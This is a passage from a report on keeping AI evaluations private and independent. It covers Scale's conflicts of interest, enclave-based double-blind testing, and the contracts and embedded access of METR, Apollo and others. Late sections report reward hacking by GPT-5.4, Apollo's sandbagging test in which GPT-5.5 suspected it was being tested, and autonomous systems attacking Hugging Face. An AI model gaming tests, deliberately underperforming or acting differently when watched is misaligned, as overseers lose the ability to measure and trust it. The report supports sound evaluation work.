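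Meta weakened this reply in 2025 by buying a large stake in Scale, which gave one of the developers that Scale ranks a financial interest in the company. Any customer can take its business elsewhere, but a large shareholder may also influence the company's decisions. Meta's rivals also have more reason to worry about what Scale learns from working with them. None of this shows that Scale has favoured Meta's models, but outsiders can't easily rule it out when the questions are secret.

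Scale still worked for Meta's rivals in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale cut dozens of jobs in a team that improves models for laboratories including OpenAI and Google, as it turned towards business and government customers. If Scale earns a smaller share of its income from AI developers, the first conflict will shrink, but Meta's stake will remain.

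### Do graders prefer familiar answers?

Bansal and Maini also argue that an evaluator can be biased without meaning to be. If the same people write answers for training and later grade models, they may prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies. GPT-4o stood in for the graders at one company, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the graders at the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. The two trained models then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answers.

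| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o was the judge and 81 points behind when Claude was.

The experiment can't show how biased each judge was. If the model trained on Claude's answers deserved to win 55% of the time, each judge favoured its own model by about 6 percentage points. If it deserved to win 61%, only GPT-4o was biased. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped settle this.

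The result also may not apply to people. In the simulation, a single model wrote all of a company's answers and then graded for that company. A real company employs many people with different tastes, so their shared bias is probably weaker. An evaluator can weaken the bias further by using different people for training and grading, or avoid it by using questions with a definite answer. SEAL's mathematics test did not depend on graders' preferences.

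The argument applies more directly to Showdown, Scale's newer ranking. Scale bases it on the preferences of people who use Outlier, the platform where it hires people to produce training data, so some of them may have helped to train the models they judge. Scale defends this by saying it can verify users' countries, professions and education, and so can show which models suit which people. Chatbot Arena has much less information about its voters. Scale could test for the suspected bias by checking whether people who have worked on a developer's training data rate that developer's models more highly than other users do.

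### Scores that outsiders can't check

Critics also object that nobody outside the company can check a private test. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue that a private benchmark lets its owner alone decide who takes the test, what it contains and how to mark it. If a model's score rises, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the owner chose easier questions.

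The same is true of NIST's photographs, yet its results are widely trusted, so secrecy alone can't be the problem. NIST has no product to sell to the companies it tests, and it publishes its results in detail. For one algorithm, Grother reports that two young men born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A buyer can learn about this weakness without seeing the photos.

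Scale could answer the objection in a similar way, by publishing detailed results and letting an outside auditor read the questions and compare them with the training data Scale has sold. This would check for both deliberate favours and accidental overlap, but the auditor would need access to confidential contracts and data.

### Private questions and a public design

In their article on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose as a general rule for such tests that the evaluator keep the *content* private and publish the *design*. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

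Their precedent is the SAT, an exam that many American universities use in admissions. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret and supervises the exam. But it publishes detailed specifications for the exam and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outside experts can judge whether the exam is useful without knowing the upcoming questions.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a student can remember and pass on only a few questions, while a developer's server can store every question in full. An evaluator that tests closed models through their developers' servers therefore needs some further protection to reuse questions as the College Board does.

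NIST fits the proposal well, except that it publishes its measures of error in advance, while Truong and colleagues would keep scoring rules private. This does little harm, because knowing how NIST counts false matches doesn't help software recognise a face. Scoring rules need more protection when a model can exploit them, as with the hidden checks in Terminal-Bench. It makes more sense to hide only the parts of a test that would help a developer raise its score unfairly than to hide all the scoring rules.

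Scale also publishes its general methods, but Truong and colleagues rate the openness of SEAL's design as only low to moderate. A fuller account would help readers judge whether the tests measure something useful. For example, Scale could publish a study of whether higher-ranked models do better in its customers' real work, as the College Board does when it compares SAT scores with grades.

Even a complete description of the test's design would not resolve the conflict of interest. Scale could fully describe a programming test and still have sold one developer thousands of similar tasks. Readers would also need to know which developers had bought related training data, and when. The SAT precedent is less helpful here because the proposal concerns what an evaluator reveals about its test, while the conflict comes from its other business.

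### An exam that becomes public

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, proposed keeping a test secret only until after the scoring. They modelled it on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems sealed before the contest. It would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, the limits on computation and the format of the answers, but not the kinds of task.
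2. They collect tasks from outside authors, who may not enter models in the same round.
3. They encrypt the tasks and publish a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model.
5. The organisers test all models with the same software.
6. They publish the scores, and then the tasks and the scoring code.

The hash lets anyone check that the organisers didn't change the tasks after seeing the results. It doesn't prove that nobody read the tasks early, so the organisers would still have to control access and conflicts of interest.

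Publishing the tasks exposes errors that might otherwise distort the ranking. Cruz and Aji cite a study that corrected the school mathematics test GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

Under the proposal, the questions are about to become public anyway, so it matters little if a developer's server stores a copy, provided that the developer can't use it before the test ends. The organisers can't be sure of this for a closed model, because the developer might change the model during the test or connect it to hidden tools. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating some questions to detect changes, but a model can give different answers by chance, and a careful developer could keep the model's answers consistent. They would therefore report results for closed models separately,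 as less certain.

The main drawback is that each exam can be used only once. New tasks are expensive, and scores from different years are hard to compare. Scores on a small exam also depend heavily on which tasks the organisers choose. If a model's scores on different kinds of task have a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over ten kinds has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Nobody had tried the full procedure when Cruz and Aji proposed it.

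Wohnig and colleagues suggest a compromise called PeerBench, which replaces a fixed share of the questions in each round and can publish the ones it removes. Keeping the rest makes rounds easier to compare. But if the organisers replaced only a quarter of the questions each time and tested closed models through their developers' servers, those developers would already have received three-quarters of the next test.

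### Independence beyond secrecy

An evaluator needs income that doesn't depend on which developer wins. NIST charges developers nothing. Wohnig and colleagues name the credit rating agency Moody's as a model of credible oversight, but companies that issue bonds pay Moody's to rate them, and many critics blamed this arrangement for the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers could help pay for testing with less risk if they all contributed to a common fund and none could choose its evaluator or withdraw its money after a bad result.

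A developer that owns part of an evaluator has an interest in its decisions even if it never buys a test. Owning the questions can also give a developer an advantage over its rivals, as OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath showed. Working with a public partner doesn't automatically solve these problems. In November 2026, Scale and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced a legal reasoning test with 1,860 scenarios and results for 19 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). The test would be most independent if the authority, which does not sell training data to the developers, controlled the questions and the marking.

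Equal treatment has to begin with the choice of questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, includes only questions that a chosen group of models failed. Suppose that models A and B can each solve half of all possible questions, and that their successes are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that B fails, A will score 50% and B will score 0%, even if the evaluator has no wish to favour A and tests both models identically.

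Readers can correct for such a bias only if the evaluator publishes how it chose the questions. Open methods also help keep a government evaluator fair, because a government may want its own country's companies to do well. NIST accepts software from anywhere, and by April 2025, 16 developers from ten countries, including China, had entered its age estimation test. A foreign developer that suspects unfair treatment can compare its published results with its own tests on similar photos, but only someone with access to NIST's photos could find out for certain.

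## Secure computing: running a secret test on a secret model

Face recognition companies send NIST their software, but developers of the strongest language models seldom give outsiders a copy. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a problem of *mutual privacy*. Secure computing is meant to solve it by running the test on the model without revealing either side's files to the other.

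### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets of information. *P*ₘ is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ is what the evaluator requires from the owner. *P*ₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and *R*ₘ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if one side requires something that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual if this happens in both directions:

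*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap between two sets, and ≠ ∅ means that the overlap isn't empty. In a typical evaluation, the sets might contain the following:

| | May want to hide | May require from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, the exact version, how the model generates its answers, safety measures | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects what it receives |
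| Evaluator | Questions and answers, methods, measures of success | The exact version, a copy without safeguards, training data, the probability of each possible next word, the model's internal activity, details of its design and training |

Evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software depended on detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer would not need to detect a test automatically, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system being tested.

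The definition counts assurances as information, so a developer doesn't need to read the questions if it can be sure that the evaluator is only running an agreed test. For an ordinary benchmark, the evaluator needs only the model's answers, not its weights. If the developer can get that assurance and the evaluator can get those answers, the overlaps disappear and neither has to give up a secret.

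### A test inside a secure enclave

Inside a *secure enclave*, the protected part of a processor, data can be decrypted and processed normally while the rest of the machine is shut out, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains. An evaluator and a developer could use one as follows:

1. They agree on a program that asks the model the questions and marks the answers, and on what the program may output.
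2. The enclave starts the program and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
3. The chip produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which code is running and which public key belongs to it.
4. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for this enclave and sends it, and the evaluator does the same with the questions.
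5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed outputs.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

The attestation relies on a secret signing key that nobody can extract from the chip. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the basic system code to the test program, and signs the list of hashes. Each side compares the list with the hashes it expects. If someone had added a line of code that saved the test questions to a disk, the hash would be different and the evaluator would not send the questions.

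*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) extends this to the score. Its enclave also signs the score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program, and adds the signed record to a public log. Users can later talk to the model inside another enclave, which proves that it is the model that received the score. This would have settled the confusion over o3 and Llama 4, whose developers released different versions from the ones behind their headline results. But the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves too.

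Agreeing on the code can bring back the original problem, because a developer that reads the marking program learns the evaluator's methods. If it doesn't read the program, it has to worry that the program will leak the model's weights. Schnabl and colleagues let the evaluator agree on the program with a regulator instead of the developer. They run it in an isolated part of the enclave and release only a single total. With 300 questions, the number of correct answers can take only 301 values, too few to encode the weights.

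### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, because a dishonest maker could sign an attestation for a fake enclave. They also have to trust that the chip has no serious flaws. Researchers have attacked enclaves in several ways, for example by working out secrets from how long operations take. Once such a flaw is known, the attestation shows whether a machine still runs the vulnerable software.

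An enclave can remove the need to trust the cloud company that owns the machine, but this depends on the software around the enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes an experiment on Microsoft's cloud with NVIDIA's H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with an enclave mode. Microsoft did not publish the code that managed the virtual machine, so the experiment still required trust in Microsoft. A hash of secret code shows only that the code hasn't changed, so someone the evaluator trusts must also have read the code.

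Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which one to believe. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe. Suppose two kinds of enclave each have a 2% chance of having been broken, independently of each other. The chance that both are broken, which would let someone fake the result on both, is 0.04%. But one broken enclave is enough to leak the questions, and the chance of that rises from 2% with a single enclave to about 4% with two.

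### Cryptographic alternatives

Cryptographers have developed methods that don't depend on a chip maker. In *secure multi-party computation*, the two sides split their data so that each piece looks random by itself. For example, suppose the computers keep only the last two digits of any sum. The evaluator can split the number 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, and the developer can split 5 into 31 and 74, which add up to 105. One computer adds 52 and 31 to get 83, and the other adds 55 and 74 to get 29. Neither computer has seen the 7 or the 5, but their results add up to 112, which gives the right answer, 12. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages. A language model does billions of multiplications for each word, so the traffic becomes enormous.

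*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measures the overhead of secure testing. Its platform can run a private test in five ways. Three rely on trusting the developer, the evaluator or a third party, and the other two use enclaves or split data. The paper compares the two secure methods with an unprotected test run by a third party, all on H100 processors.

| Model | Seconds per item, unprotected | In an enclave | On split data | Traffic on split data for the whole test |
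|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.32 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.2 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.3 | 198,997 GB |

For Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while computing on split data took 232 times as long. The full test of 5,153 items would take about five minutes in the enclave and nearly 18 hours on split data. The two computers would also exchange about 39 GB per item, which takes about 13 seconds over their connection, so the network was evidently the bottleneck.

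Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is fair for their test but less so for a modern one. In LAMBADA, the test they ran on Llama 2, the model only has to predict the last word of a passage. A model that writes out its reasoning has to repeat the calculation for every token, or piece of a word. Even if each new token took a tenth as long as the measured item, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes. The method also doesn't hide the model's architecture. Its most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly, so a developer could enter a different model from the one it had promised.

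Another method, *homomorphic encryption*, lets the developer run its model on encrypted questions without decrypting them. The evaluator then decrypts the answers. This needs much less communication than splitting the data but far more computation, and by itself it doesn't prove which model the developer used.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced a score without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then runs the test and proves that those weights produced the score. This protects the public from a false score, but the developer can still see the evaluator's questions if it runs the model on them in the ordinary way. Bucknall and colleagues examined two designs for audits with zero-knowledge proofs and found that both assume the developer can see the whole audit. They also knew of no cryptographic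 method for proving that a company isn't logging the requests to its API. Such a proof is hard to imagine, because a company can copy a question without changing the model's answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs also require a lot of computation for large models. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than enclaves, though they did not measure the difference themselves. On present evidence, only GPU enclaves hide both the model and the questions efficiently enough for routine tests of large models.

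### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Rajore's experiment used public models and tests, so it measured speed without putting any real secrets at risk. Later in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested whether two organisations could carry out the whole procedure together. OpenMined develops PySyft, an open-source program for working with data that its owners won't release. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines PySyft with enclaves, split data and zero-knowledge proofs, depending on what the parties need.

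*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial involving staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of its own, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. Each side also prepared invented data in the same format as its real files, so that a researcher could write and try out the test program without access to those files. Both sides then read and approved the code, and an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it.

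The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run, and some asked for a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser. Half an hour is a minor delay for a finished test, but an evaluator that revised its program ten times would spend nearly five hours on approvals. The researcher could also see the model's architecture during the trial. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the architecture of its own models.

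Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries of news articles and toxic conversations. Amazon's enclaves were less suitable for this because they ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, so the researchers had to compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on a similar processor, no enclave | Full model on a GPU, no enclave |
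|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The enclave itself caused little of the delay, since the same model ran only about a tenth faster without it. It roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, and the rest of the increase came from the lack of a GPU. At these speeds, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 75 hours in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost as little as five times the normal amount. Judging by Rajore's figures, the cost may be even lower.

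Faster hardware may not fully solve the problem caused by compression, because a very large model may still have to be compressed to fit. The enclave can prove that the developer made the compressed copy from the full model, but not that the two behave alike, and here their scores differed by 7.5 points. A developer could pass a safety test with a compressed copy and then sell a full model that behaves differently.

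The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the trial, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested the model on unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on unreleased prompts of its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers.

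MLCommons has good reason to want this protection. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the prompts in its safety test describe dangerous situations, and each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for official results.

The trial shows that a large company will put a commercial model into an enclave for an outside test. It is much weaker evidence about the largest models. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the August announcement, gives neither the scores nor the extra cost. Google also supplied the cloud service that ran the enclaves. An enclave is supposed to keep out the machine's owner, but here the owner had also developed the model. The evaluators' protection would be more convincing if they could inspect all the software,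 or if another company had supplied the machines.

NIST has also begun to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards. These could help with the slowest part of the 2024 trial, because two organisations that already accept a standard program have less to negotiate.

### Larger models and more complicated tests

A single enclave may not have room for the largest models, which run on many GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that H100 enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Trask and colleagues warn that linking many enclaves creates new risks, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal how the model works. The trials so far don't show how serious this would be for a leading model.

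Evaluators often need transcripts as well as a score, to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, misunderstood the instructions or ran into a broken tool. An enclave can send transcripts to the evaluator alone, but the developer may fear that the test program will hide stolen data in them. Suppose a test of Llama 3.1 produces 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits, and the transcripts could hold about 1 MB of hidden data. The compressed model takes up about 4 GB, so copying it would take nearly 4,000 such tests. But a description of the architecture or a list of secret safety instructions would easily fit into 1 MB. A developer could therefore reasonably release transcripts after checking the program for attempts to reach such details.

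Asking a model the same question repeatedly only adds to the cost, but tests that change along the way are harder to run. An expert who tries to get dangerous advice from a model reads each answer before writing the next question, so the enclave has to stay open and send out text throughout the session. Evaluators also make many changes to the test program, and these need fresh approval. In its account of joint tests of AI agents with Singapore, UK AISI repeats a lesson from earlier exercises, that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

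Tools that connect to the outside raise a similar difficulty. A model can repair software inside an enclave if the files and the command line are there too. But if it has to search the web, each search could reveal part of a question to an outside company. The evaluator could put a saved collection of web pages into the enclave, but this wouldn't test how the model uses the live internet.

In a sealed test, the developer also can't keep the request logs that Anthropic and ARC Prize disagreed about. The two sides could include the developer's safety monitor in the agreed program and let it report only how many alarms it raised, though a test of dangerous abilities would set off many false alarms.

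Evaluators could use enclaves to answer some questions that they can't answer through a developer's API, such as whether their test items appear in a model's training data. The developer won't release the data and the evaluator won't release the items, but a program in an enclave could compare the two and report only the number of matches. Processing a large model's training data this way would take a lot of computation, though the developer could first prepare a compact index of it.

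### Checking a test that the developer can't see

If a secret test contains errors, a developer that sees only the score can't find them. Invented sample questions reveal faults in the format, but not errors in the answer key to the real questions.

Rajore and colleagues propose that an independent auditor check a random sample of the test items. If fewer than 95% of the items were good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items would all be good is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A much smaller sample is enough when errors are common. If 42% of the items had faults, as Epoch AI found in FrontierMath, the chance that ten randomly chosen items would all be good is less than 0.5%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises an error on sight, which is hard to do in research mathematics.

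A dishonest evaluator could show the auditor a good test and use a bad one on the model. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the evaluator commit to every item in advance with a code that hides the item and prevents later changes to it. The auditor chooses which items to inspect. The enclave then checks that the test it runs is the one the evaluator committed to. On split data, the evaluator would need a zero-knowledge proof to show that it used the committed test.

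The auditor can't replace everything a developer contributes. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early test by the evaluator now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators would sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knew, but would remain more independent.

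That reply works better for measuring a model than for repairing it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the government testers during critical phases of their work on the company's safeguards. A sealed test hides the failed requests that engineers need to make such repairs, so the evaluator would have to release them afterwards.

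## METR, Apollo and others: evaluators under contract and inside the company

An enclave suits a finished test, but people who look for dangerous abilities or hidden faults usually revise their tests as they go and need to read transcripts. Most of them work under a simpler arrangement, in which the developer lets an outside team use the model before release and the team runs its own tests without handing over the test files. A contract sets out what the team may see and publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few of these teams work inside their companies, where they can examine how a model was trained as well as how it behaves.

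### Testing a model before release

METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without human help. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person. A model with a time horizon of six hours at 50% reliability should complete about half of the tasks that take a person six hours. METR's *Updates* include summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

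In tests like these, the tools and files can stay on the evaluator's machines while the model runs on the developer's. At each step, the developer's server receives the instructions, the contents of any file the model opens and the output of its commands. It doesn't receive the scoring program unless the model finds and opens it. A developer that logged this data could reconstruct much of a task from a single run, but would have to write its own scoring program.

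A few long tasks can greatly change an estimate of a model's time horizon. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Leaked solutions to some of the longest tasks could probably raise an estimate by a similar amount. Evaluators need transcripts as well as scores, because the scores alone would not have revealed the shortcuts.

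According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own results. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning. The tests covered long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and cyberattacks.

Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's experiments instead of running their own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. This kind of review doesn't risk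 exposing a secret test, but the reviewers depend on the developer's evidence.

Government institutes sometimes test models with questions that come from the developer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute a set of malicious requests about cyberattacks, and the institute's experts found a single method that got the model to help with all of them. Keeping the requests secret from OpenAI would have been pointless, since OpenAI had supplied them. The new information was the method, which OpenAI needed to see in order to block it.

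Evaluators also need a lot of computing time. In another of the institute's tests, in which models attack a simulated network, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator that can't afford long runs may underestimate the danger. METR relies on donations but has accepted free access and tokens from the companies it works with.

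### How METR handles its tasks

METR's confidentiality policy mainly protects the developers' secrets. According to METR (2026), staff sort information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. They refer to an unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. Only the researchers evaluating the model can run it and see its output, and they work in a secret copy of METR's software.

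METR treats its own tasks less strictly. More of its staff can see them, and it eventually publishes much of its work on tasks, methods and infrastructure. Its description of the policy includes no rule for which tasks stay private. People outside METR may also have known some tasks from the start, because in December 2023 it offered a bounty for task ideas, specifications and tested implementations.

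This difference in treatment is understandable, because METR can replace a task, but if it leaked a developer's secrets, it could lose access to that company and perhaps to others. Publishing tasks also lets other people find errors in them, which FrontierMath's secrecy made harder. But a task that takes an expert a day or more is expensive to replace, and once it is public, any developer's training data may include it.

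An evaluator that keeps its tests from developers also has to protect them from everyone else. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. It still called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that holds unpublished tests and the secrets of several AI companies will probably attract more attempts.

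### The contract terms that OpenAI published

OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The excerpts give OpenAI a lot of control over what evaluators publish and place no limits on what OpenAI does with the evaluators' tests. The full contracts may contain other protections.

An evaluator may use its "work product" for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so an evaluator with an embarrassing result would have to trust the company not to withhold approval for other reasons.

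Anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential. The evaluator can say more after the model is released. But the rule applies to each version of a model separately, and evaluators often test early versions or ones with fewer safeguards, which the public never gets. Results from those versions remain confidential after the launch.

Another clause makes the work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. The evaluator also couldn't use confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI.

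How the clause affects an evaluator's tests depends on when the evaluator wrote them. The clause exempts information the evaluator already had, so METR should remain free to use a test it built before signing. Tests written during the job have weaker protection. The excerpts don't define "work product", but they provide for OpenAI to license it back to the evaluator in some cases, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns it. If the term covers new tests, OpenAI could own them, as it owns the FrontierMath problems, and the evaluator might need permission to run them on a rival's model.

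One excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. It uses the neutral terms "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party", so it may protect an evaluator's material as well as OpenAI's. If so, a test that an evaluator shared in December 2026 would lose this protection in December 2028 unless it counted as a trade secret.

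Nothing in the excerpts stops OpenAI from training on an evaluator's items, using them for validation or commissioning similar ones. A clause forbidding this would be easy to write, because OpenAI already requires evaluators to keep its information secret and "not to use it in any way" beyond the agreed work. If OpenAI accepted the same duty for the evaluator's tests, it couldn't train on the items or use them to choose between versions of a model. Whether it could still buy similar problems would depend on how a court read "use", so an evaluator would be safer with a contract that covers that case explicitly.

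OpenAI lists zero data retention among the support it gave the GPT-5 evaluators, but only "where needed", and doesn't explain who decides when it is needed. An evaluator with a secret test would reasonably say that it always is. ARC Prize could refuse to test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew its promise of zero retention, because ARC Prize's test didn't depend on a contract with Anthropic. An organisation whose main work is testing before release has less freedom to refuse. Zero retention also covers only what passes through the model, so it wouldn't protect task files or draft reports that the evaluator sends to OpenAI's staff.

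OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either directly or with credit for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator that hopes for more work from the company still has a reason to avoid offending it.

### OpenAI's advice on private tasks

To deal with leaks, OpenAI's 2026 playbook sensibly advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also recommends that their reports describe the tasks well enough for readers to understand which skills or faults the test covers, as far as security and confidentiality allow. Truong and colleagues similarly propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. METR goes further by eventually publishing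 tasks, which works well if it has already replaced them.

However, the playbook leaves it to the evaluator to detect leaks and doesn't commit OpenAI to preventing them. Asking a model to recite a task can reveal memorised text, but it won't reveal that the developer used the task to choose between training methods. OpenAI is in a much better position to check, because it can search its training data and knows which tests its teams ran during development. An evaluator could ask OpenAI to check both and report what it finds.

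OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, so that poor tools don't lead them to underestimate a model. If the evaluator keeps the files on its own machine, using Codex probably exposes little more of a test than an ordinary run would, because the questions go to OpenAI's servers either way.

Keeping the tasks private doesn't stop models from recognising a test. The playbook cites Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo could find this only because OpenAI let it read the reasoning.

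### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

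Some outside work had already moved in this direction. Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* lists GPT-5.6 Sol under July 2026, compared that model with checkpoints from before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR noted a few redactions in the report and said the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

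In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the promise does not specify how much those evaluators may see.

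### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

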